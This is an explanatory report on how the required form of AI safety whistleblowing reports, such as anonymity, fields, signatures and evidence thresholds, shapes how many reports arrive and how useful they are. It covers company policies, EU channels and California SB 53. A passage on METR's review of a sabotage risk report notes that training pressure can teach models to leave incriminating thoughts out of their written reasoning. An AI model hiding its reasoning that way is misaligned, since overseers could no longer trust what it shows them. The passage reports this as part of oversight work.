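# How the required form of AI safety reports affects how many arrive and how useful they are

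## What a reporting requirement is and where it acts

People who work at AI companies, and outsiders who test the companies' systems, sometimes learn of safety problems that managers, boards or governments have not heard about. Companies and governments set up reporting channels to collect this knowledge. These are designated routes for raising a concern, such as a hotline, a web form, an email address or a named official. Channels usually have formality requirements, which are conditions a report must meet before anyone accepts it or acts on it. For example, the reporter may have to give a name, write an account, fill in set fields, sign a statement or supply documents. These requirements affect how many reports arrive and how much an investigator can do with each one.

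AI companies publish little about the reports they receive, so most of the evidence on formality requirements comes from other fields, including finance, aviation, medicine and manufacturing. How well that evidence applies to AI depends on what happens to a concern between when someone has it and when someone acts on it. The invented example that follows shows those steps.

An engineer at a large AI company maintains the software that delivers its models to customers. The company's published safety policy requires staff to test, before each release, how much the new model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. A few days after a release, she looks up the results. The test is marked "complete" on the release checklist, but she can find results only for an earlier version of the model. Someone may have skipped the test, or the results may be on a server she can't access.

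### The path of a report

The engineer noticed the problem only because she looked. Colleagues who stopped at the word "complete" noticed nothing, and a reporting channel cannot collect concerns that nobody has. She also knows of only one missing file. In contrast, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, judged that at least 90% of the well-known whistleblowers they studied (people who report suspected wrongdoing, usually at their own organisation) knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Because the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, it cannot show how many others had partial information like hers and kept quiet.

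She then has to decide whether to speak and risk retaliation, which is any harm done to someone because they reported, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, although famous cases may be harsher than ordinary ones. The evidence for AI companies is mostly anecdotal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

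Instead of filing a report, a person in her position may ask a colleague in chat where the results are. This is an informal concern, meaning a question or worry that someone raises in conversation or chat and that the organisation does not count as a report. Often this will be enough, since the colleague may find the file. But if he never answers, the company has no record that anyone asked.

To go further, the engineer must find a channel, and some people have trouble finding one. *Blowing the whistle during the first wave of COVID‐19*, a study of Quebec nurses, describes one who wanted to report a lack of protective equipment and asked everyone what the official channel was, but nobody could name it. Another insider in *Call on AI Companies* admitted that they knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. The engineer must also choose between an internal report,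 made inside the company, and an external report, made to a government or another outside body. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report externally, and more than 80% made their last report externally. For outside evaluators who work within AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a fixed order: a designated senior employee, then an independent oversight body, then in exceptional cases a government. The external stages are hard to secure while such assessments remain voluntary.

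Suppose she opens the company's web form. It has boxes for her name, the rule that someone broke, the date and supporting documents, and she can fill in perhaps half of them. Formality requirements act directly at this step, and she may close the page. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that health-care staff frequently regarded formal channels as cumbersome and unreliable. In one study, staff had to turn complex concerns into legally verifiable documents before a formal channel would accept them. The reviewers warned that formal procedures may especially stifle less concrete worries, such as hers. Most of the studies were qualitative and British, so they are better evidence that concerns are lost this way than of how often it happens. The requirements also act on the earlier steps, because someone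 who has heard what the form requires may never open it.

If she does send it, the report goes to triage, where someone decides whether to investigate it, pass it on or close it. That person may have only two lines of text to go on, and may mostly handle very different kinds of reports. Australia's corporate regulator surveyed 134 companies that had received 8,095 disclosures in a year (ASIC, 2025). On average, the companies judged that only 39% of disclosures fell under the legal protections for whistleblowers, and 68% of companies named workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances as the most common subject. Someone used to such reports could easily classify a missing test result as a quarrel between teams.

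An investigator then has to understand the test, get access to the restricted server and, very likely, ask the engineer something. A usable report has enough detail, and enough chance of follow-up questions, for someone to investigate it. Detail and contact can partly replace each other, so two lines from someone who answers messages may be more useful than four pages from someone nobody can reach. Some companies therefore run a two-way anonymous channel, a mailbox through which investigators can question a reporter without learning who it is.

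The last step is feedback, if any, to the person who reported. If the investigator finds the results on the restricted server and closes the case without telling the engineer, she still has her original suspicion and becomes suspicious of the reporting channel as well. She and the colleagues she talks to may not report their next concerns.

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international guideline, divides the handling of reports into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. All four come after the engineer has noticed a problem, decided to report it and chosen a channel. Even a company with careful case records will therefore have no record of concerns that were never reported.

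### Kinds of formality requirement

Identity requirements determine who knows the reporter's name. With a named report, the recipient knows it. With a confidential report, someone knows it but has a duty not to pass it on. With an anonymous report, nobody who handles the report knows it. Reporters may overlook the limits of confidentiality. Under ISO's definition, the recipient may share the name with people who need to know it and must disclose it where the law requires.

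The medium can be speech, free text or set fields, and ISO accepts all three. Set fields help a reporter remember facts she might leave out, but they fit badly when the form's designer did not foresee her kind of problem. An attestation is a signed statement that the report is true, sometimes under penalty of perjury.

An evidence threshold is how much a reporter must know or show before the report is accepted, investigated or legally protected. The threshold can differ for each. A company may accept a report based on a hunch but investigate only if the reporter provides a document, while the law in its country protects only reports based on reasonable belief. ISO describes a reasonable belief as one that rests on the person's own observation, experience or information, and that another person in the same circumstances would share. The engineer probably meets that standard, but she would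 not meet one that required proof that nobody ran the test.

A reporting requirement also defines what counts as a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies should be required to report incidents to authorities only above a defined threshold, and that sharing near-misses and early warning signs should be voluntary. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones become hard to find. That is a real problem, though the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are also the companies that would have to file. A similar rule inside a company would exclude the engineer's report, since nothing harmful has happened yet.

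These requirements vary independently, as four versions of her report show.

| What the engineer does | Identity | Medium | Attestation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the head of safety one line: "I think we skipped the pathogen test" | Named | Free text | None | None |
| Uploads the checklist, the old results and a timeline to a mailbox, without her name | Anonymous | Set fields and files | None | Heavy |
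| Telephones an ombudsman who promises to keep her name back | Confidential | Speech | None | Her own account |
| Has a lawyer file a government form while keeping her signed declaration and her name | Confidential | Set fields | Signed | Documents |

The anonymous version gives an internal investigator the most documentation, while the named one is a single line. A debate about "formal" versus "informal" reporting therefore combines choices that a company can make separately. These choices still affect one another in practice. If access records show that only four people opened the old results, attaching those results to an anonymous report narrows the likely reporters to those four.

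### Measuring volume and quality

The usual measure of volume is the number of reports per 100 employees per year. A company of 2,000 people with 33 reports in a year has a rate of 1.65, which was the 2025 median in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). NAVEX sells hotline and case-management software, and its figures cover 4,052 organisations in many industries. The Australian median in ASIC's survey was 0.22.

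Much of such a gap can come from how organisations count reports. NAVEX found a median of 2.36 among organisations that log every source, including emails and open-door conversations, and 1.06 among those that log only hotline and web reports. NAVEX also excludes from its benchmark any organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year. ASIC compared its own result with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, but warned that the figures are not directly comparable. The 2.21 matches NAVEX's figure for organisations that log every source, while the median for all organisations in its benchmark that year was 1.57.

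Even an accurate count of reports doesn't show how many problems a company has, because the count also depends on what share of them staff report. A company with 10 safety problems whose staff report 80% of them would receive eight reports, and so would a company with 40 problems whose staff report 20%. Of ASIC's 134 companies, 30 received no reports, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC acknowledged that staff there may settle problems early by other means, or that little may go wrong, but it urged companies with few or no disclosures to ask whether employees know about the programme and trust it.

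The most common measure of report quality is the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that an investigation found wholly or partly true. NAVEX calculates it without the cases closed for "insufficient information", which matters for any study of formality. Suppose a company closes 100 reports, of which 30 prove true, 40 prove untrue and 30 contain too little information to judge. NAVEX's rate would be 30 out of 70, or 43%, while the rate over all closed reports would be 30%. If the company then refused all reports with too little information, NAVEX's rate would stay at 43%. It would not reflect the work saved or the loss of any true concerns that a few questions might have uncovered among those 30 reports.

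The substantiation rate also depends on the subject of the report and on the investigator. In NAVEX's data for 2025, investigators substantiated 83% of reports of imminent threats but only 16% of reports of retaliation, possibly because motive is hard to prove. ASIC found an average rate of 15% at companies that typically finished investigations in under three weeks, compared with 26–33% at slower ones, though the fast group had only four companies. The rate also excludes concerns that nobody reported. A company that insisted on signed proof might receive two reports a year and confirm both, for a rate of 100%, while 20 other employees did not report their suspicions.

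Completeness is the share of the facts an investigator needs that a report contains. Those facts are what happened, when, to which system, and how the reporter knows. A reader can score completeness against a fixed list. But a complete report may concern a trivial matter, while an investigator can learn exactly which results to look for from the engineer's one line. Completeness at filing also leaves out what the reporter adds later in answer to questions. NAVEX tracks part of this with a follow-up rate, the share of anonymous reports whose reporter returned to the system at least once, but a reporter may return without answering any questions.

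The number of serious problems found through reports is the measure closest to the purpose of a reporting channel. It includes only problems that the organisation would otherwise have missed or found later. Such problems are rare, so one company's yearly figure may be zero or one by luck, and people disagree about which problems are serious. The figure also rises when a company becomes more dangerous. A study comparing two sets of formality requirements needs several of these measures, and preferably an outside estimate of how many problems there were to report.

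### Why AI concerns strain ordinary channels

Companies and legislatures built most reporting channels for breaches of law, and the engineer may have no breach to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that legal protection usually depends on reporting the right topic through the right procedure, and that the topic is often a violation of law. Its example of a risky act that may break no law, a company releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, is close to the engineer's case. Employees had complained of this gap in a 2024 open letter. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that the letter followed news that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. California's SB 53, enacted after the California report, narrows the gap.

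The evidence is also technical and secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that US federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer only if the disclosure is confidential and made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If skipping the test broke no law, the engineer may take a legal risk by attaching the results to an external report, and she would have to take that risk to use a channel that requires documents. The results might also help someone misuse the model, which is a reason to restrict who receives them even where the law would let her send them.

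The number of people who could have seen the evidence also affects how anonymous a report can be. Dozens of employees might come across a padded expense claim, but if only four people could open a set of test results, even an unsigned report describing them narrows the possible reporters to four. The investigator will probably have to begin by questioning the same four people.

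## What AI companies require of employees who report

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two large AI companies that have published reporting policies for their staff, and neither would require much of the engineer. Both accept anonymous reports and protect people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong. Each company's definition of a report matters more, because its duties to investigate, reply and keep a record depend on that definition.

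### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A separate policy governs reports that someone has breached the RSP. The RSP's May 2025 version committed the company to setting up a process for staff to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the RSP. This channel existed before Anthropic published the rules for reporting in December 2025. Anthropic gave staff a revised version of the rules in February 2026 and, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), posted it publicly on March 24.

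Before either version was public, one Anthropic employee went through the steps for filing a report and stopped just before sending it. The hardest step was finding the channel. The employee had to remember that it existed, then search the company's internal short links for the right name. The link led to a two-page policy, and from there to an anonymous reporting platform run by an outside company. Anyone could open the platform from a personal device, even after leaving Anthropic. The reporter would describe the concern in free text, attach documents if they wished, and receive a random password for logging in later to add information and exchange messages.

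The same employee never expected to need it and would have raised the concern on Slack, the company's workplace chat, usually in a channel open to all staff. But this employee trusted the company's management. The employee also saw no good way to protect someone whose report could only have come from them, beyond Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

The December 2025 version offered a third-party hotline, by web or telephone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies. According to its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the hotline uses NAVEX software, and reports go to the RSO, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the RSO. AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Research partners and outside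 evaluators can apparently use the hotline too, but AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify the extent of their access.

The February 2026 version adds an email route, encourages staff to get in touch informally, and announces a planned Slack workflow. Unlike the earlier version, it also specifies that an informal conversation is not a "report" and that no investigation starts until someone formally submits one.

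This helps the engineer because she can ask where the results are without accusing anyone or working out whether a gap in the records breaches the RSP. People who would never open a hotline page may well send an informal question.

However, an informal question triggers few of the company's obligations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, commits the company to investigate each report promptly, document the report and the findings, and correct any problems it substantiates. The board of directors receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including those that investigators did not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. Assuming that "report" means the same thing in both documents, none of these duties applies to an informal inquiry. The engineer could accept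 a reassuring but mistaken answer, leaving nothing in the record that reaches the board.

Version 3.4 also widens staff's choice of recipient to the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though that member may be part of management. Under the earlier system, the board's designated recipient was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Outsiders asked at the time how anyone could use the channel to complain about either of them.

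Anthropic guarantees anonymity only to people who use the hotline tool. Email and Slack are easier to use, but they normally show who sent the message. If the engineer asks about the missing results in chat and files an anonymous report about them two weeks later, anyone who read her question can guess who wrote the report. An employee who might want anonymity later therefore has a reason to avoid the informal route, even though Anthropic built it for people who are still unsure.

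Anthropic also tells reporters to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details. This limits what an outside hotline provider holds, and it spares the reporter from deciding whether she may lawfully copy a file. The report need not be much worse for it, since an investigator inside the company can look up the file. The engineer could name the model, the checklist entry and the folder where she looked, without attaching anything. Her report would then depend more on follow-up, because the investigator would have to reconstruct what she saw from her description. If she described the folder badly and never logs in again, the investigation may end there.

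Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and that they do not require certainty. The companies were answering a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces their answers.

### OpenAI's two procedures

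OpenAI launched its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to the announcement of its *Raising Concerns Policy*. In the first published version of the policy (2024), which was three pages long, OpenAI told staff to raise concerns in whichever way they found most comfortable and suggested a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (revised January 12, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

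OpenAI staff can still choose whether to report misconduct to their manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. OpenAI asks staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to report it anyway, but warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is "too vague". It therefore sets a very low threshold for accepting a report and a higher one, which it does not define, for investigating it.

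OpenAI recommends that staff first raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions, such as research meetings and launch reviews, because it says these questions need a lot of context. Staff can escalate to Compliance or use the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure. For anonymous safety concerns, OpenAI promises that Compliance will follow up and say when the review is over, but it sets no deadline.

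At OpenAI, the engineer could not tell which procedure to use for her report. If a manager skipped the pathogen test on purpose, that was an intentional violation and therefore misconduct. If the team forgot the test or assumed the earlier results were good enough, her report would concern a gap in the launch process or noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP. OpenAI lists both as AI safety concerns. She cannot tell from a missing file whether the omission was deliberate, and finding out usually takes an investigation.

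There is still a case for the lighter procedure. Many disputes about safety involve no wrongdoing, and colleagues may become defensive if an investigator conducts interviews over every disagreement. A one-line report is also enough for the review to examine whether the people who approved the release knew that the results were missing. Much depends on whether Compliance moves a case to the misconduct procedure when it appears that they did, and the policy has no explicit rule for that.

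OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line. Investigators may use the line to ask for more information or a meeting, and the reporter can refuse. In the European Union, OpenAI needs the reporter's explicit consent to share their identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. In Korea, it may have to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. Contractors should go to their own employer first if their concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency.

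AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revision significantly or partially addressed eight of them, although OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance. Transformer pointed out that the old policy sent concerns through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person raising them. AIWI noted that the new policy meets California's requirement for an anonymous channel, but still found no way to appeal an outcome and no published measures of how well the system works.

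### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Much less is public about the other companies. Google DeepMind referred the Future of Life Institute to Google's Code of Conduct and several internal policies. The code lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation, but the Institute did not accept it as a public whistleblowing policy. Meta's code links to an online Integrity Line and mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which the Institute could not retrieve. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

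xAI keeps its policy private. The explanation that it gave in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from July of that year, was "Only applies to xAI employees", which would be equally true of many policies that other companies publish. By its own answers in the November survey, xAI accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter. Of the five kinds of concern on the Institute's list, it ticked only violations of laws and regulations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five, including breaches of a company's own safety framework and credible safety concerns that break no rule. If xAI's answer is complete, the engineer's report would fall outside the policy unless skipping the test was also illegal. No box on a form would have stopped her, but the definition of a valid subject would have had the same effect.

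Neither the Institute's index nor AIWI's comparison of company policies covers Microsoft, so neither can be used to compare Microsoft's channels with those of the other companies.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a whistleblowing system. The table shows the five American companies' scores on the features most closely related to the form and handling of a report.

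| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several internal channels (written, spoken, in person) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Channel operated by an outside provider | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Good-faith or reasonable-cause standard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Confidentiality of the reporter | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
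| Written acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular measurement of effectiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average, all 29 items | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three Chinese companies in the index did worse. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 on every item, and Alibaba averaged 0.5. The American companies scored high for ways to submit a report, so reporting to them is fairly easy on paper. They scored close to zero for what happens afterwards, and the Institute found almost no commitment to answer a report by a given date.

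The scores are based on public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), allowed companies to skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient. The published answers come from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Z.ai declined the whistleblowing section. There are no published answers from Meta, so its zeros may partly reflect what it had not disclosed.

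The Institute also seems to have credited some unpublished practices and not others. Anthropic had no public policy at the time but received 10 for two-way anonymity. Google DeepMind stated in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, but it received 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. OpenAI ticked the box for full protection of outside disclosures, which covered journalists, and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. It received 10 for protecting disclosures to the media.

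Small gaps in the overall average mean little, because a single item can change the ranking. The Institute's figures match those obtained by averaging the items within each of five categories and then averaging the five results. The category on reporting channels has eight items, so each counts for one-fortieth of the total. Anthropic's 0 on the item for an outside provider seems inconsistent with the NAVEX hotline that AIWI described a month later. A 10 on that item would have raised Anthropic's average from 4.7 to 5.0 and moved it from third place to first.

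The scores also predate Anthropic's publication of its rules and OpenAI's 2026 revision of its policy. OpenAI had told the Institute that it had no specific timelines, but it now has them for misconduct.

### How many reports the companies receive

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. The campaign's appeal, AIWI's *AI Companies*, asks for two levels of openness beyond saying that a policy exists. At Level 1 a company publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as how many reports it received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing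 cases, so the Level 2 request is ordinary in some industries.

Anthropic published its policy five months into the campaign, apparently without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name to Transformer, responded by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Publishing the policies could at least help insiders understand them. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their own company's system. One former insider believed that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, learning how to report was enough to identify a person as a possible reporter.

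AIWI found that none of the major AI companies published measures of effectiveness. It credited Anthropic with promising to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally, and noted that the company had already shared some usage information with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That information amounts to one sentence. While reviewing Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage (harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe), METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

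This zero covers one subject, not all reports, and comes from the company itself. It is also weak evidence that there was nothing to find. During the same review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. There may have been no RSP breach for an employee to report, but the information was inside the company, and a direct question from an outsider brought it out. METR separately recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a statement about finding none would carry more weight.

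There are no known public figures on how many reports Anthropic received before and after it introduced the informal route in February 2026. The company's directors should be able to see any change in the number of formal reports from the quarterly updates, but the change would be hard to interpret without a record of the informal inquiries. Suppose that eight people filed reports in the six months before the informal route was introduced, and that five filed reports and 30 made informal inquiries in the six months after. The fall in reports could mean that quick answers settled three honest misunderstandings, or it could equally mean that three people with real problems asked a question, got a poor answer and went no further.

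## What governments require of people who report AI concerns

An employee who gets a poor answer from the company, or doesn't expect a good one, can take the concern to a government. The European Union, California and New York have channels the employee might use. Most require little, and several accept anonymous reports. Qualifying for legal protection from retaliation is harder, because it depends on the reporter's job and what the report is about.

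### The European AI Office's three channels

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It runs three reporting channels with very different requirements.

The Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of AI models or of certain AI systems, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. According to the European Commission, they can also use the tool's mailbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether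 it has the power to handle the case. Feedback on what it has done should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel sets a low evidence threshold. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), insiders do not need definite proof of a violation, and the Office also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had given some advice on the channel's policies, so it was not a detached reviewer, but it said that it could not verify the protections in practice. One insider it surveyed wanted a channel where they could feel certain that they were authorised to share the information, which matters in a field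 where the evidence is often a trade secret.

Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool. Complainants must give their identity and contact details, name the country where the incident occurred, and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They receive a reference number to use in later messages. The European Commission says it will tell them if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit, and that it may refer the complaint to a national authority if they consent. It does not promise feedback by any date.

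The third channel, which the Commission announced in July 2026, is for downstream providers, meaning companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. It is the most formal of the three. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to fill in a form, sign it and email it to the Office. The company must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint, and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents but does not require them. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission's privacy statement says that it cannot process a complaint if a mandatory field is left blank.

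The Office has reason to ask these complainants for their names, because it has to check whether they are entitled to complain and because an accused company has a right to defend itself. PPC Land reports that the parties concerned can access the file of a downstream complaint, and that the Commission keeps the personal data in it for ten years after closing the case. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company that depends on a large supplier cannot safely assume that the supplier will never learn who complained. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel.

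The engineer with the missing pathogen test could use only the whistleblower tool, which requires the least from the person reporting. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, so a skipped test might breach it. The complaint tool excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the third channel accepts complaints about those breaches only from downstream providers.

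Outsiders who test models may have no channel for reporting problems. If a firm finds a problem while evaluating a model under contract, its staff can probably use the whistleblower tool because the firm has a professional connection to the provider. An independent researcher who finds the same problem in the public version of the model may not qualify. The complaint tool does not accept complaints that a provider neglected its duties under Article 55, even from someone willing to give a name and a full description.

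The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports any of the three channels has received, although the whistleblower tool has been open for a year. Such figures would be weak evidence of the effect of form. The channels are open to different people and cover different breaches, so a difference in numbers between the anonymous tool and the signed form could have several causes.

### Protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive

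The AI Office can accept a report even if the law doesn't protect the person who made it. The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to prohibit retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. But when the whistleblower tool opened, the Commission said that the Directive would not automatically cover such reports until August 2, 2026. Until then, reporters had to rely mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality, unless their concern also fell in an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

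Article 87's protection appears to have taken effect on schedule on August 2, 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable, though this has not been directly confirmed. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that amendments that came into force in July postponed part of the Act, but there is no sign that they postponed Article 87.

Employees still depend on how their country has put the Directive into national law. In a guide to the Directive written before that date, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act, and noted that the Commission had found shortcomings in several national laws, including in their measures against retaliation. The Irish government had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI.

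The Directive itself sets few requirements for the form of a report. Reporters are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information is true and shows a breach, even if an investigation finds none. Attempts to get around a rule also count as breaches. Reporters can go to the company, to an authority or to both at once, without waiting for the company to finish its own inquiry. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to show that the report was not the reason.

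Under the Directive, reporters may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest, which is a reason to attach only the relevant page of a test report. Reporters who go public must meet stricter conditions for protection than those who report to an authority. Normally they must first have used an official channel without getting an adequate response, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a likely cover-up.

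Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days, and give feedback within three months. American AI companies scored close to zero on both deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's index.

The Directive leaves each country to decide whether its authorities accept anonymous reports, and some do not. The AI Office's tool is therefore easier to use than some national channels. But Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected employees to get the strongest legal protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then pass the case to Brussels. If they are still right, employees in some countries have to choose between reporting anonymously through the AI Office's tool and getting the strongest legal protection.

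AIWI says that people outside the EU, such as an engineer in California, can use the whistleblower tool, but the Directive protects only those whose working relationship is governed by EU law. US securities law might protect some American employees if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. They would have to follow a separate procedure, and AIWI advises them to see a lawyer first.

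### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates "frontier developers", the companies that train AI models using the most computing power. Its whistleblowing rules do not require a report to the government to take any particular form, so a report needs no name, written account, signature or documents. The rules do limit who is protected and what a report may be about.

The main protections apply to a "covered employee", which the statute defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A scientist who runs the pathogen test would qualify, but the engineer, who maintains delivery software, probably would not. Contractors and outside evaluators also appear to be excluded, because the definition refers to employees.

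Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing information, or using a contract to prevent the disclosure. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and safety.

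The catastrophic-risk standard is hard to meet. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

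If a colleague of the engineer's on the testing team learned that the model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and that the company released it anyway, they would have a good case. A missing test result shows only that the company may not know how dangerous the model is. The model could be harmless, so it would be difficult to argue from the missing result alone that there is a specific and substantial danger.

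The second situation fits the missing test much better. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company promised in its framework to run the test before each release and didn't, it may have broken the law, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. SB 53 therefore narrows the gap that the California report described.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to a person with authority over them. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not "covered employees" under its own terms. The engineer could therefore report the skipped test to the Attorney General as a suspected violation, but California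 law would probably not protect her if she reported a serious danger that broke no rule.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists, the public or foreign regulators, so SB 53 would not protect a report to the European AI Office.

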